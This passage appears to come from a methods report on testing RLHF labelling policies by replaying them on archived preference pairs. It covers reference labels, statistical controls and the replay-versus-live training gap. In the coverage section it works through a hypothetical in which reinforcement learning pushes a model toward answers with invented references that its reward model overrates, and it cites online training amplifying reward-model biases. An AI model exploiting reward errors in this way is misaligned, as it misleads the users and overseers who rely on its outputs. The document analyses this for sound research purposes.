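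If experts are too expensive, a second ordinary annotator can provide the reference. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removes one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI agree with the remaining annotators. The same idea works for a router if one person's label is available to buy and another's is the reference. With people right on 75% of pairs and the AI on 90%, human-labelled pairs now score 62.5% instead of 100%, and AI-labelled pairs still score 70%. The random router lowers the overall score from 70% to about 69.5%, so the replay correctly shows that the router did harm.

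This still favours people if they share mistakes that the AI doesn't make. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* found that preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy, and a second annotator who also overlooks factual errors will confirm the first one's label. If annotators are careless, the comparison can favour the AI instead. *The Alternative Annotator Test* warns that an AI can pass simply because the people it is compared with are weak annotators.

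### Majority votes and split opinions

A majority vote makes a stronger reference. If three annotators are each right on 75% of pairs and make independent mistakes, their majority is right on about 84%. But the vote must exclude the label the router buys. An annotator whose own vote counts matches the majority 81% of the time, while an AI that is right on 90% of pairs matches it only 77.5% of the time, so the worse labeller looks better. When the reference is the majority of three other people, the annotator's score falls to 67%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses the estimates to infer the correct labels, but an annotator who shares the group's biases can look reliable.

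Researchers often discard the pairs on which votes split. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) drops comparisons on which three annotators all give different answers or the majority calls a tie, and *RMB* checks its AI labels on pairs where all three annotators agreed. This makes the reference more dependable, but a router also has to decide about contested pairs, and it may request most of its human labels for them. A test that leaves them out gives little evidence of whether the money spent on human labels is well spent.

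The alternative is to use the proportion of people who prefer each answer as the reference. If six in ten people prefer answer A, the reference is 0.6, and choosing A scores the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person. An AI that always picks the majority answer then scores 60% on this pair, while a single human label scores $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ on average, so an AI can represent a group better than one of its members does.

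This requires several labels per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains reward models to reproduce such fractions, keeps only comparisons with at least two labels. The choice of reference can also change which AI labeller looks best. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two methods, one that asks a model to state the split and one that runs it repeatedly and counts its answers. Counting predicted the majority label better, but the researchers recommend asking for the split when the aim is to capture disagreement.

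Annotators may split because they have different tastes or because some of them are guessing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help to distinguish the two cases, because people with a settled view should mostly repeat it, while people who were guessing will often switch.

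The right reference depends on why the developer is asking people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. If they stand in for the designers, the designers' own labels are the reference, and the designers can overrule any annotator. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, experts or a majority vote make sense as the reference. If they provide evidence about what the public thinks, the developer needs to estimate how opinion is split, so low agreement isn't a sign of bad work.

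Coyne's remaining role is authority, in which people's choices count because of who they are. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has this authority, which would justify the circular score by making the human label correct because a person gave it. Coyne thinks authority takes a random or representative group, along with the developer's consent to be bound by the group's choices. The stored label in a typical archive comes from one paid worker, so even on this view it can't serve as the correct answer by itself.

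## Which rival explanations can a replay rule out?

Suppose a new router scores 1.5 points higher than an old one in a replay. Both routers used the same prompts and answers and took their labels from the same archive. The team scored them on the same test pairs and used the same recipe for any models it trained. The gap therefore can't come from differences in any of these. In a live comparison, two policies may get different annotators or run in different weeks, and either difference could produce a gap on its own.

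In symbols, a policy's score is $V(d,D)$, where $D$ is everything the replay holds fixed and $d$ is the set of choices the policy makes. The gap between two policies is

$$V(d,D)-V(d',D)$$

so it must come from their choices or from chance in training. Its size still depends on $D$, and a policy that wins on one archive may lose on another.

Two policies' choices can also differ in several ways at once. The new router may have won because it picked the right pairs, or merely because it bought more human labels. Each of these controls tests one such alternative:

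| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| A random router that buys as many human labels | The policy bought more human labels |
| Routing scores shuffled within each topic | The policy only picked the right topics |
| Equal numbers of training pairs | The policy produced a larger training set |
| Equal error rates in the human and AI labels | The labels were more accurate, whoever gave them |
| Several training seeds | One training run was lucky |
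| A threshold set on half of the data and scored on the other half | The team picked the best of many results |

### More human labels, or the right topics?

As before, a random router that buys as many human labels shows how much of the gain comes from the extra labels alone. But a router can beat the random one and still do nothing more than recognise topics. Take a pool of 10,000 pairs, half about facts and half about writing style:

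| | Facts | Style |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 70% |
| People right | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs the router sends to people | 200 | 1,800 |

Suppose the router gains 200 correct labels, or 2 points. A random router would send about 1,000 style pairs and 1,000 fact pairs, gaining 100 correct labels on style and losing 100 on facts. Its net gain would be about zero, so the new router looks good by comparison.

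The team now shuffles the routing scores among the pairs within each topic. The router still sends 200 factual pairs and 1,800 style pairs to people, but the pairs within each topic are random. It gains 180 labels on style and loses 20 on facts, a net gain of 1.6 points. Topic therefore explains 1.6 of the 2 points. Sending 2,000 random style pairs to people would gain the full 2 points, so the team could replace the confidence score with this simpler rule.

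The same shuffle works within each language or band of answer length. Studies often lack this kind of control. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which compares a selector with random choice, notes that its prompts come from existing datasets and that it didn't control for topic or difficulty.

### More training pairs, or better ones?

Margatina and Aletras call one dataset better than another only if the two are the same size and an identical model, trained in the same way, does better on it. Labelling policies easily break the first condition. A policy that buys three labels per pair ends up with a third as many pairs, and one that discards disputed pairs also ends up with fewer.

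The team can randomly cut the larger training set to the size of the smaller one, retrain, and repeat this a few times. If the lead disappears, the extra pairs explain it. Those pairs may still be a good reason to use the policy, but they aren't evidence that it chooses well. The number of training steps and the weight of each label should match too. The weights did not match in the RLTHF comparison.

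Human labels might help because they are more accurate than the AI's, or because people make different mistakes. To separate these explanations, the team can add mistakes to the more accurate source. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of pairs and people on a smaller share $b$, flipping a random share

$$f=\frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

of the AI's labels brings it down to the human level. With $a=90\%$ and $b=80\%$, this means flipping 12.5% of them. The team then trains one reward model on the human labels and another on the degraded AI labels for the same pairs.

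Apart from chance, any remaining difference must come from the pattern of the mistakes. If the AI often favours the longer answer, a reward model can learn that preference, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out. The control is imperfect because random flips also affect easy pairs, where real labellers seldom make mistakes. Matching the error rates separately for easy and hard pairs would help, but the quality of the match depends on the accuracy of the reference labels used to calculate those rates.

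### A paired test

Even after these controls, the gap may come from which pairs happen to be in the archive. Suppose a router sends 280 of 2,000 pairs to people. Only the people are right on 69 of these, only the AI is right on 39, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 172. Routing adds a net 30 correct labels, raising accuracy from, say, 87.5% to 89.0%.

If people and the AI were equally good on such pairs, each of the 108 disagreements would be a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{108}$, so

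$$z=\frac{69-39}{\sqrt{69+39}}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{108}}\approx2.9$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. This calculation is McNemar's test, from 1947. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), for comparing language models, uses an exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The test can also compare two routers, in which case the team counts the pairs whose final labels differ between the routers.

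Comparing the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate samples would miss this result. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point, so the gain of 1.5 points would give a $z$ of only 1.5. The paired standard error is about 0.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the improvement with the formula

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}-\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

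where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two systems' expected scores on the same question. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores cuts the variance by a third. Here pairing cuts it by about three quarters, because the router leaves the AI's label in place on 1,720 of the 2,000 pairs.

### Pairs that share a prompt

McNemar's test treats every pair as separate evidence, but preference datasets often contain several pairs with the same prompt. If six pairs share a prompt about an obscure law that the AI has got wrong, people may beat the AI on all six, but those results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

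Write $g_i$ for the gain on pair $i$, which is 1 if routing corrects the label, −1 if routing spoils it and 0 otherwise. Miller's standard error for paired comparisons with groups adds up the deviations within each prompt $c$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(g_i-\bar g)\Big)^2}$$

Six deviations of 1 contribute 36 to the sum if they come from the same prompt, but 6 if they come from six different prompts. When gains on the same prompt are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

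Resampling can also estimate the standard error, without a formula. The team draws prompts at random with replacement, takes all the pairs for each drawn prompt, recalculates the gain, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the resulting gains is the estimate. Drawing single pairs instead would break up the groups and make the estimate too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its data contain several paraphrases of each one.

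The correction can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only about 10%. In the router example, suppose every prompt has six pairs and the gains within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then $1+5\times0.3=2.5$ times as large, and $z$ falls from 2.9 to 1.8, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

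### Lucky training runs

When a replay ends with a trained model, the result also depends on the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* ran each experiment with three seeds. It isn't a pure replay, because the trained model writes new answers and AI judges label them, but it shows how much seeds can matter. Its measure of success is how often the judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training:

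| Trained model and judge | Random choice | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, judged by Beaver-7B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judged by GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. In the first row, the selector leads by 21 points, but with three runs each, the standard error of that lead is about 16 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. In the second row, random choice leads by 19 points with a standard error of about 1, so chance variation between seeds is a poor explanation.

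On general benchmarks, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points on average with random choice (standard deviation 15.9) and nothing with the selector. The paper suggests that selection may protect weaker models from collapse. But the random-choice figures would be the same if one run lost 28 points and two lost almost nothing, so the evidence for this combination may come from a single bad run.

Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, ran one selector 100 times on the same dataset, and on average it beat random choice. But some averages of three or five randomly drawn runs, the number most papers use, fell below random choice. Averages of 50 runs all came close to the true figure. Fixing the seed would make the results steadier, but they decided against it because the labels that suit one set of starting weights may not suit another.

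Training a large reward model fifty times would take a lot of compute. Training small networks on top of a frozen language model, as Melo and colleagues did, takes much less. Another option is to average each question's result over several saved versions of a model before comparing. In an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over five consecutive versions raised $z$ from 1.7 to 3.5. However, consecutive versions come from the same training run and share the effects of its random seed, so this doesn't replace training with extra seeds.

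### The best of many thresholds

A team that tries every threshold and reports the best one will usually find a gain even if routing is useless. Suppose people and the AI are equally likely to be right on each of 1,000 pairs, and they disagree on 200. The team sorts the pairs by the AI's confidence and raises the threshold one pair at a time. At each disagreement, switching to the person's label adds one correct label if the person is right and removes one if the AI is. The total therefore rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses, and the team picks the threshold where it peaked.

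With $m$ disagreements, the average height of the peak is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi}}-\frac12$$

which is 10.8 labels for $m=200$. The router appears to gain 1.1 points, although its true gain at every threshold is zero. The overstatement shrinks as the archive grows:

| Pairs in the archive | Disagreements | Average gain at the best threshold | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3.1 points | 0 |
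| 1,000 | 200 | 1.1 points | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.35 points | 0 |

Trying several confidence measures would raise these figures further. They would be lower if people were clearly worse than the AI on most pairs, because the total would soon drift downwards.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose the score at which a questionnaire flags someone as depressed. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study that drew 1,000 samples of 100 people from a large dataset and picked the best cutoff in each. The chosen cutoffs ranged from 5 to 17, and on average the share of cases that the questionnaire caught looked 7 percentage points too high. With samples of 1,000 people, the cutoffs ranged from 8 to 13 and the share looked 1 percentage point too high. Levis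 and colleagues found the same pattern for a second questionnaire, using data from 44,503 people.

The team can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one half of the archive and scoring it on the other. In the example with useless routing, the average gain on the second half is zero. All pairs with the same prompt should go into the same half, or the second half won't be an independent test. Scoring on half the data makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large, but the team can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. Because the two halves will probably produce different thresholds, the average measures the procedure for choosing a threshold rather than any single threshold.

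Choosing among policies has the same effect as choosing among thresholds. If a team replays forty useless policies and tests each against a baseline at the 5% level, about two will differ significantly by luck. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in Chandrahas's library, compares the smallest of the forty p-values with $0.05/40=0.00125$, the next with $0.05/39$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The router with $z=2.9$ has a p-value of about 0.004, which is convincing if it was the only router tested but too large to pass Holm's procedure if it was the best of forty.

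Chandrahas applied the correction to a published table of nine language models' scores on a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas couldn't use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of those gaps.

### Audits of published selectors

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, tested four selectors against random choice on five image datasets. For most datasets, they started with 5, 25 or 100 labels per class and added more in batches of the same size. They compared three ways of training the classifier and ran each experiment three times. They developed their set-up on three of the datasets and held out the other two to test whether the results carried over.

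They also tuned three training settings before selection began, which most earlier studies had not reported doing. With this tuning, random choice beat the results recent papers had published for their own selectors on two standard datasets. The tuned classifier reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while an earlier study had needed 1,000.

Using the same training recipe for both policies rules out a difference in recipe as the explanation for a selector's lead. However, the lead may exist only because the recipe is bad for both. A team can check this by tuning the recipe on the seed labels and repeating the comparison.

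BADGE, a selector that picks uncertain and varied items, never did worse than random choice. Two other selectors did worse than random choice on one held-out dataset, which the researchers say they could not have predicted from the development datasets. Selectors generally helped most where some classes were rare. That advantage may not carry over to preference pairs, because swapping the order of the two answers swaps the label, so neither label is naturally rare.

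The BADGE result comes from three runs per setting, which Werner and colleagues found too few to place a selector reliably above or below random choice on one dataset. The result held across many settings, which makes it more believable than a single three-run average. Werner and colleagues' benchmark used 50 runs per experiment on images, text and tables. No selector was best everywhere, and the best one on text and tables did worse than a simpler rule on images.

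Other audits also suggest that the set-up matters a lot. In trials on text, Ghose and Nguyen found that changing the text representation and classifier affected the gain over random choice more than changing the selector did. *nnActive* (2025) identifies four pitfalls in studies of selectors for 3D medical scans, including testing in too few settings. None of these audits used preference pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* comes closest to filling that gap and found no consistent advantage over random choice, but it tested only one selector.

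Controls that use only the stored data cannot rule out that a policy won because its labels share mistakes with the reference. They also cannot rule out that its lead depends on the old answers or on how annotators behaved before the policy was in use.

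## When can stored pairs stand in for live training?

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs of answers. A labelling policy decides who labels which pairs, and the team trains a reward model on the labels and collects no more labels after that. All the answers existed before the policy made its first choice, so the policy would face the same pairs in live use, and a replay can reproduce the whole procedure. The replay can also include training a language model by reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores the new answers and the labelling policy has no more decisions to make.

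Many methods, such as *CoAct* and *ActiveDPO*, keep labelling while the model trains. The labels then affect which pairs come next:

```
 labelling policy --> labels --> reward model --> trained model
        ^                                               |
        |                                               |
        +---------------- new pairs <-------- X --------+

 X = the link that a replay cuts
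```

(With DPO, the labels train the language model directly, but the loop is otherwise the same.)

In a live run, different labels in the first round produce a different trained model. That model writes different answers for the second round, and the policy chooses among those. In a replay, the policy chooses among stored answers that another model wrote, and these don't change as the trained model learns. If the starting model wrote the stored answers, the first round still matches a live run, but the mismatch builds up from the second round on.

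### Conditions for using stored pairs

Stored pairs can stand in for live training if four things are true:

1. The pairs arrive independently of what the policy and the trained model have learnt, as Li and colleagues' replay theorem also requires.
2. The stored answers cover the kinds of answers that the trained model will write.
3. People would still give the stored labels today.
4. The team measures the outcome it wants to make a claim about.

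With a single round of labelling, the first condition holds automatically. Poor coverage would then harm the live procedure as much as the replay, so the two would still match. It would also make accuracy on stored test pairs a poor guide to the trained model's quality.

In a loop, the first condition always fails, so a replay can only approximate a live run. The quality of the approximation depends largely on coverage.

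### Measuring coverage

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under whatever process wrote the stored answers, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ its probability under the trained model. A standard measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

$C$ is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the trained model can write something that the process that produced the archive never would.

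The ratio limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If $e(x,y)$ is the size of its error on an answer, then for the same prompts

$$E_\pi[e]=E_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e\right]\le C\,E_\mu[e]$$

so the average error on the trained model's answers is at most $C$ times the average error on the stored ones.

Here is an example in which this goes badly. Answers come in three kinds, and the reward model is wrong about only one of them:

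| Kind of answer | True score | Reward model's score | Share of the archive | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 70% | 5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 2 | 29% | 15% |
| Detailed, with invented references | 0 | 3 | 1% | 80% |

About 2% of the pairs in the archive contain one answer with invented references and one answer of another kind, so the mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy by only about 2 points. The average error is $0.01\times3=0.03$.

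Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards the answers with the highest scores. The share of answers with invented references rises from 1% to 80%, so $C$ is 80 and the average error grows 80-fold, to 2.4. The reward model's average score rises from 1.31 to 2.75, while the true average falls from 1.28 to 0.35.

In a live loop, people could correct this. If the trained model wrote both answers in each new pair, about 32% of the pairs would contain one answer with invented references and one of another kind, and human labels on those pairs would teach the reward model to score invented references lower. Only 2% of the archived pairs contain that comparison. If the archive had no answers with invented references, no labelling policy could request a label on one, so a replay could not distinguish a policy that would fix the problem from one that would miss it.

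A replay can also rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose an AI labeller has the same weakness for invented references but makes no other mistakes, while people are right on 90% of pairs of every kind. The AI is right on about 98% of the archived pairs, so a team would choose it over people. In live use, training on its labels would lead the model to invent references. Once 80% of answers contained them, the AI would be right on only 68% of new pairs.

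Real answers don't come sorted into kinds, and the ratio for whole answers is hard to use. If a model is 10% more likely than the archive's source to write each of the 200 words in an answer, the ratio for that answer is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. A team therefore has to group similar answers or compare them by a measure of similarity, and the result depends on the grouping or measure it chooses.

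Stored answers can differ noticeably from a model's own even before training starts. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared each model's own answers with the stored ones on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The models gave their own answers the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. This suggests that stored answers are often unlike what a new model would write, but it doesn't measure $C$, which also requires the answers' probabilities under the process that wrote the archive.

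Live training can improve its own coverage, unlike training on a fixed archive. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that, with large enough batches, each update brings the model to a region around the target where coverage is better, and that this better coverage guarantees a smaller error at the next update.

### What happens when all the labels come from the start

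In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. A reward model learned from these comparisons while the agent learned to earn higher scores from the reward model. The agent kept producing new clips as it improved.

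The researchers then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for most of the Atari games, the same numbers as with continuous labelling. A program labelled each pair by checking which clip had earned more reward in the underlying task, so the labels contained no human error.

The agents still did badly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Clips from early in training presumably show many missed balls and few winning shots.

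The labels already followed the true reward, so better annotators couldn't have solved this problem. A team that replays a router on stored pairs could find near-perfect label accuracy and still have the same problem.

### The same pairs in a different order

Stored pairs may not be enough to replace live training, even when the archive contains the right answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models at Google DeepMind.

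They started from four public preference datasets and had a model with 11 billion parameters relabel all the pairs. It served as the simulated labeller and later as the judge. They then trained language models in two ways:

- In offline training, the language model learned directly from the relabelled stored pairs.
- In online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same stored pairs. The language model wrote new answers throughout training, the preference model labelled them, and the language model learned from those labels.

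Both versions used the same loss. The online version had no further access to the large labeller, so any advantage had to come from how it used the same information.

The researchers compared online training with training on stored pairs at equal distances from the starting model, because training too far against an imperfect signal eventually makes answers worse. Online training generally gave better results at a given distance, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful replies than for harmless replies and Chat Arena, a set of chatbot comparisons.

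They then saved all 128,000 pairs (4,000 steps of 32 pairs each) from an online run in order. Training a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs in the same order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the hardware.

Next, they shuffled the pairs saved from the online run and trained on them again. For the most part, the result was little better than with the original stored pairs. Coverage can't explain this, since the shuffled set contained every answer and label from the online run. It seems to matter that the model trains on answers like its own current ones at each stage.

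On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. With a simpler loss that only makes the winning answer more likely, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. Larger language models also narrowed the gap on two of the three datasets tested. A team that uses the simpler loss or a large model may therefore lose less by training on stored pairs, although the models in this study are old and small by current standards.

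Replaying a saved run in its original order exactly matches live training only for the labelling policy that produced the run. If a new policy changes labels in the first batch, the model being trained diverges from the one in the saved run, and the saved pairs gradually stop resembling what it would write. How quickly this happens probably depends on how much the policies disagree. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs a little did no harm, but that results got much worse with more shuffling. A log from a live run may therefore be good enough to test a policy that would have given nearly the same labels, but this is a guess, because the experiment changed the order of the pairs and not their labels.

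Better answers don't solve the problem either. The starting model improved only slightly when the researchers trained it on pairs in which the fully trained online model had written both answers. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, even though its answers were worse. If a replay ends by training a language model, the stored answers' similarity to the starting model's answers matters more than their quality.

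The study also gives a reason to be careful about measuring accuracy on stored pairs. As online training went on, the preference model became less accurate on the new answers, because they were less and less like the pairs it had learned from. The researchers also used the offline-trained language models to predict which stored answer was better, and the models' accuracy correlated little with the quality of the answers they wrote.

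### When live training does worse

Live training doesn't always do better in more recent work. In *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, offline DPO raised a model's score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept it there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. Both took their labels from the same Skywork reward model.

The paper's explanation is that online training amplifies the reward model's biases. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates, the reward model labels those answers as winners, and the next round of training strengthens the tendency. With offline training, the reward model labels the pairs only once, so the language model cannot repeatedly exploit those biases.

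New answers help only if the labeller judges them well. In the example with invented references, an AI labeller makes the problem worse in each round, while people could correct it. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online training can expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons hide, but it is limited to the answers the model actually writes.

*CroCo* doesn't really contradict Tang and colleagues. It trains models on their own generations, so its offline pairs were probably close to what the model would have written at the start of training. Tang and colleagues also found that such pairs work best for offline training. But the comparison is one experiment with one reward model, which is too little evidence to conclude that stored pairs are generally better.

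Whether a replay underestimates or overestimates a labelling policy probably depends on who labels the new answers. It may underestimate a policy that would send the trained model's strangest answers to people, because the archive contains few answers like them. It may overestimate a policy that relies on a biased AI, because the trained model can't exploit the bias over several rounds when the answers come from an archive.

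### Better reward models, similar behaviour

Comparisons on stored pairs can also mislead when the team measures the wrong outcome. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and using it to select comparisons. They tested each method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, navigating a maze and twirling a pen, with up to 60 comparisons per task. A program generated noisy labels from the true rewards.

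The researchers first measured the probability that each reward model assigned to the correct labels on held-out comparisons. The methods differed markedly, and the researchers' own method did as well as or better than the others overall. They then trained agents with the reward models. These agents all performed about equally well, and either matched or fell slightly behind agents trained on the true rewards.

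A team with only the first measure would have concluded that one selector was clearly better, but choosing that selector would not have given the team a better agent.

One possible reason is that all the reward models were good enough. Another is that the second test couldn't detect the differences between them. The agents learned from fixed recordings of behaviour, and Zhou and Biyik point out that an agent trained only on expert recordings will mostly copy the expert and largely ignore the rewards. To check for this, they also trained agents with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, these agents did worst and agents with true rewards did best, so the rewards made some difference there. But a test that can distinguish true rewards from none may still be unable to distinguish two decent reward models.

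The study didn't test live training either. The agents never produced new behaviour for the labeller to compare, and this type of training keeps an agent close to the recorded behaviour. A reward model with serious errors about unfamiliar behaviour would therefore have done little harm. In live training, the agents might have found and exploited those errors, and the differences between selectors might have mattered more.

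The first measure also has a weakness. When the researchers replaced the program's labels with crowdworkers' labels, none of the five methods predicted preferences better with its selector than with random choice. They suggest that the crowdworkers' preferences differed from each other, which a model of a single person's preferences can't represent.

A team can apply the zero-reward idea to language models by training one model on stored pairs with random labels. If that model is nearly as good as one trained on real labels, the test is too insensitive to compare labelling policies, so similar results for two policies mean very little.

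### Eleven labelling methods, replayed and live

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence because it tests the same methods on stored pairs and in a live training loop. Its router, BayesianRouter, chooses which of four reward models should label each pair, not whether a person or an AI should.

The router first learns from 50,402 stored pairs which reward model tends to be right on which kind of pair. It then keeps updating these estimates while the language model trains. It raises its estimate of a reward model when the language model fits that reward model's label easily compared with the rest of the batch. This could favour reward models whose labels merely match the language model's existing preferences. Wu and Lu acknowledge the risk but argue that such a reward model would lose its advantage as the language model changed.

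In the live version, the language model wrote six answers to each prompt and trained on pairs made from them. In the replay, it trained on 2,939 stored pairs with human labels from RewardBench 2. The model no longer generates its own training pairs in the replay, but both it and the router still change during training. The human labels served only to check whether the router had picked a reward model that labelled the pair correctly.

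The table compares the full router with a version that stops learning before the language model starts to train:

| Test | Live, no updates | Live, with updates | Replay, no updates | Replay, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 61.61 | 63.23 | 56.72 | 57.63 |
| MT-Bench | 57.50 | 58.75 | 56.41 | 56.76 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 64.40 | 66.20 | 57.71 | 58.15 |
| GSM8K | 74.68 | 75.66 | 68.39 | 68.76 |
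| MMLU | 56.85 | 57.39 | 54.82 | 54.93 |
| Correct labels | not measured | not measured | 87.92 | 88.23 |

The first three tests measure how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) measure the percentage of correct answers.

Updating helped on every test, both in the replay and live, but the gains were small. The live gain was one prompt out of 80 on MT-Bench and 13 questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K. Label accuracy improved by nine pairs out of 2,939. Wu and Lu give no error bars for these results, so chance could account for much of any one difference.

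The gains from updating the router look larger live, as expected if updating helps it keep up with the trained model's changing answers. However, the live runs also used far more training data and improved the language model more overall. On AlpacaEval-2, the updates account for about 12% of the total improvement over the starting model in both cases (1.62 of 13.23 points live and 0.91 of 7.63 in the replay), so there is no sign on this test that they were especially useful in the live loop.

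Wu and Lu also tested nine other methods both in replay and live, including each reward model on its own, a majority vote and a random router. Calculated from their scores for all eleven methods, the rank correlation between replay and live results on AlpacaEval-2 is 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. The full router came first both times, and the random router and the weakest reward model came last both times.

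The middle of the ranking was less reliable. One reward model came fifth in the replay and ninth live. The router without updates beat the best single reward model in the replay but finished slightly behind it live. Eight of the eleven live scores lie between 59.5 and 61.9. With 805 test prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so some of these changes in order are probably due to chance.

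This suggests that a replay can rule out bad labelling policies even when the live version has a loop, but can't show which of two good ones is better. The evidence comes from a single study that used reward models as labellers instead of people. The live runs were also fairly short, with one pass over the prompts, so the trained model had limited time to move away from its starting point.

### Choosing stored pairs that resemble the model's answers

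If the trained model's answers drift away from the stored ones, a team can try using only the stored pairs that are still relevant. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training before each of two rounds and had the language model answer the stored prompts. They compared its answers with the stored ones using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then retrained the reward model on the 2,000 most similar of about 75,000 pairs and continued with reinforcement learning.

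They tried four ways of measuring similarity. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the result to that of ordinary training, with the first round before each arrow and the second round after it:

| Model's answer resembles | Against 2,000 random pairs | Against all 75,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both stored answers | 54% → 55% | 38% → 41% |
| The winner in half of the pairs, the loser in the other half | 50% → 53% | 36% → 55% |
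| The losing answer | 53% → 57% | 37% → 55% |
| The winning answer | 56% → 59% | 40% → 41% |

In the first round, with 2,000 pairs of each kind, similar pairs beat random ones in three versions and tied in the fourth. In the second round they won in all four, but by then the reward model had trained on about 4,000 selected pairs, compared with 2,000 random ones. In two versions, the similar pairs also beat the full dataset in the second round. The selection did change with the model, since only 51% to 71% of the chosen prompts were the same in both rounds.

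This is encouraging but weak evidence. The language model was GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and was already old at the time. Each win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling error can't explain why two versions rose to 55% against the full dataset while the other two stayed at 41%. The filters are similar, so the large difference has no obvious cause and may come from variation between training runs. The extra pairs and training may also explain some of the improvement in the second round.

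The embedding model measured similarity of style more than content. In the example with invented references, a style filter could match the trained model's answers to honest, detailed ones because the two look alike. The team would then think the archive covered the new answers, even though it had no labels on invented references.

Another option is to keep all the stored pairs but reweight them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to pairs whose answers the current model is more likely to write, just as inverse-propensity weighting corrects a log. The paper argues that ordinary RLHF may never reach the best model, even with unlimited data, if the reward model learns only from the starting model's answers. Refitting the reward model after every update would be ideal but would take too much computing, so the method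 refits it only occasionally.

Weighting works poorly when the archive has few pairs like those the trained model produces. In an archive of 10,000 pairs where 1% of answers have invented references, only about one pair has them in both answers. After training, 64% of the model's new pairs would be of this kind, so that one stored pair would need 64% of the total weight. Its label, right or wrong, would dominate the training of the reward model.

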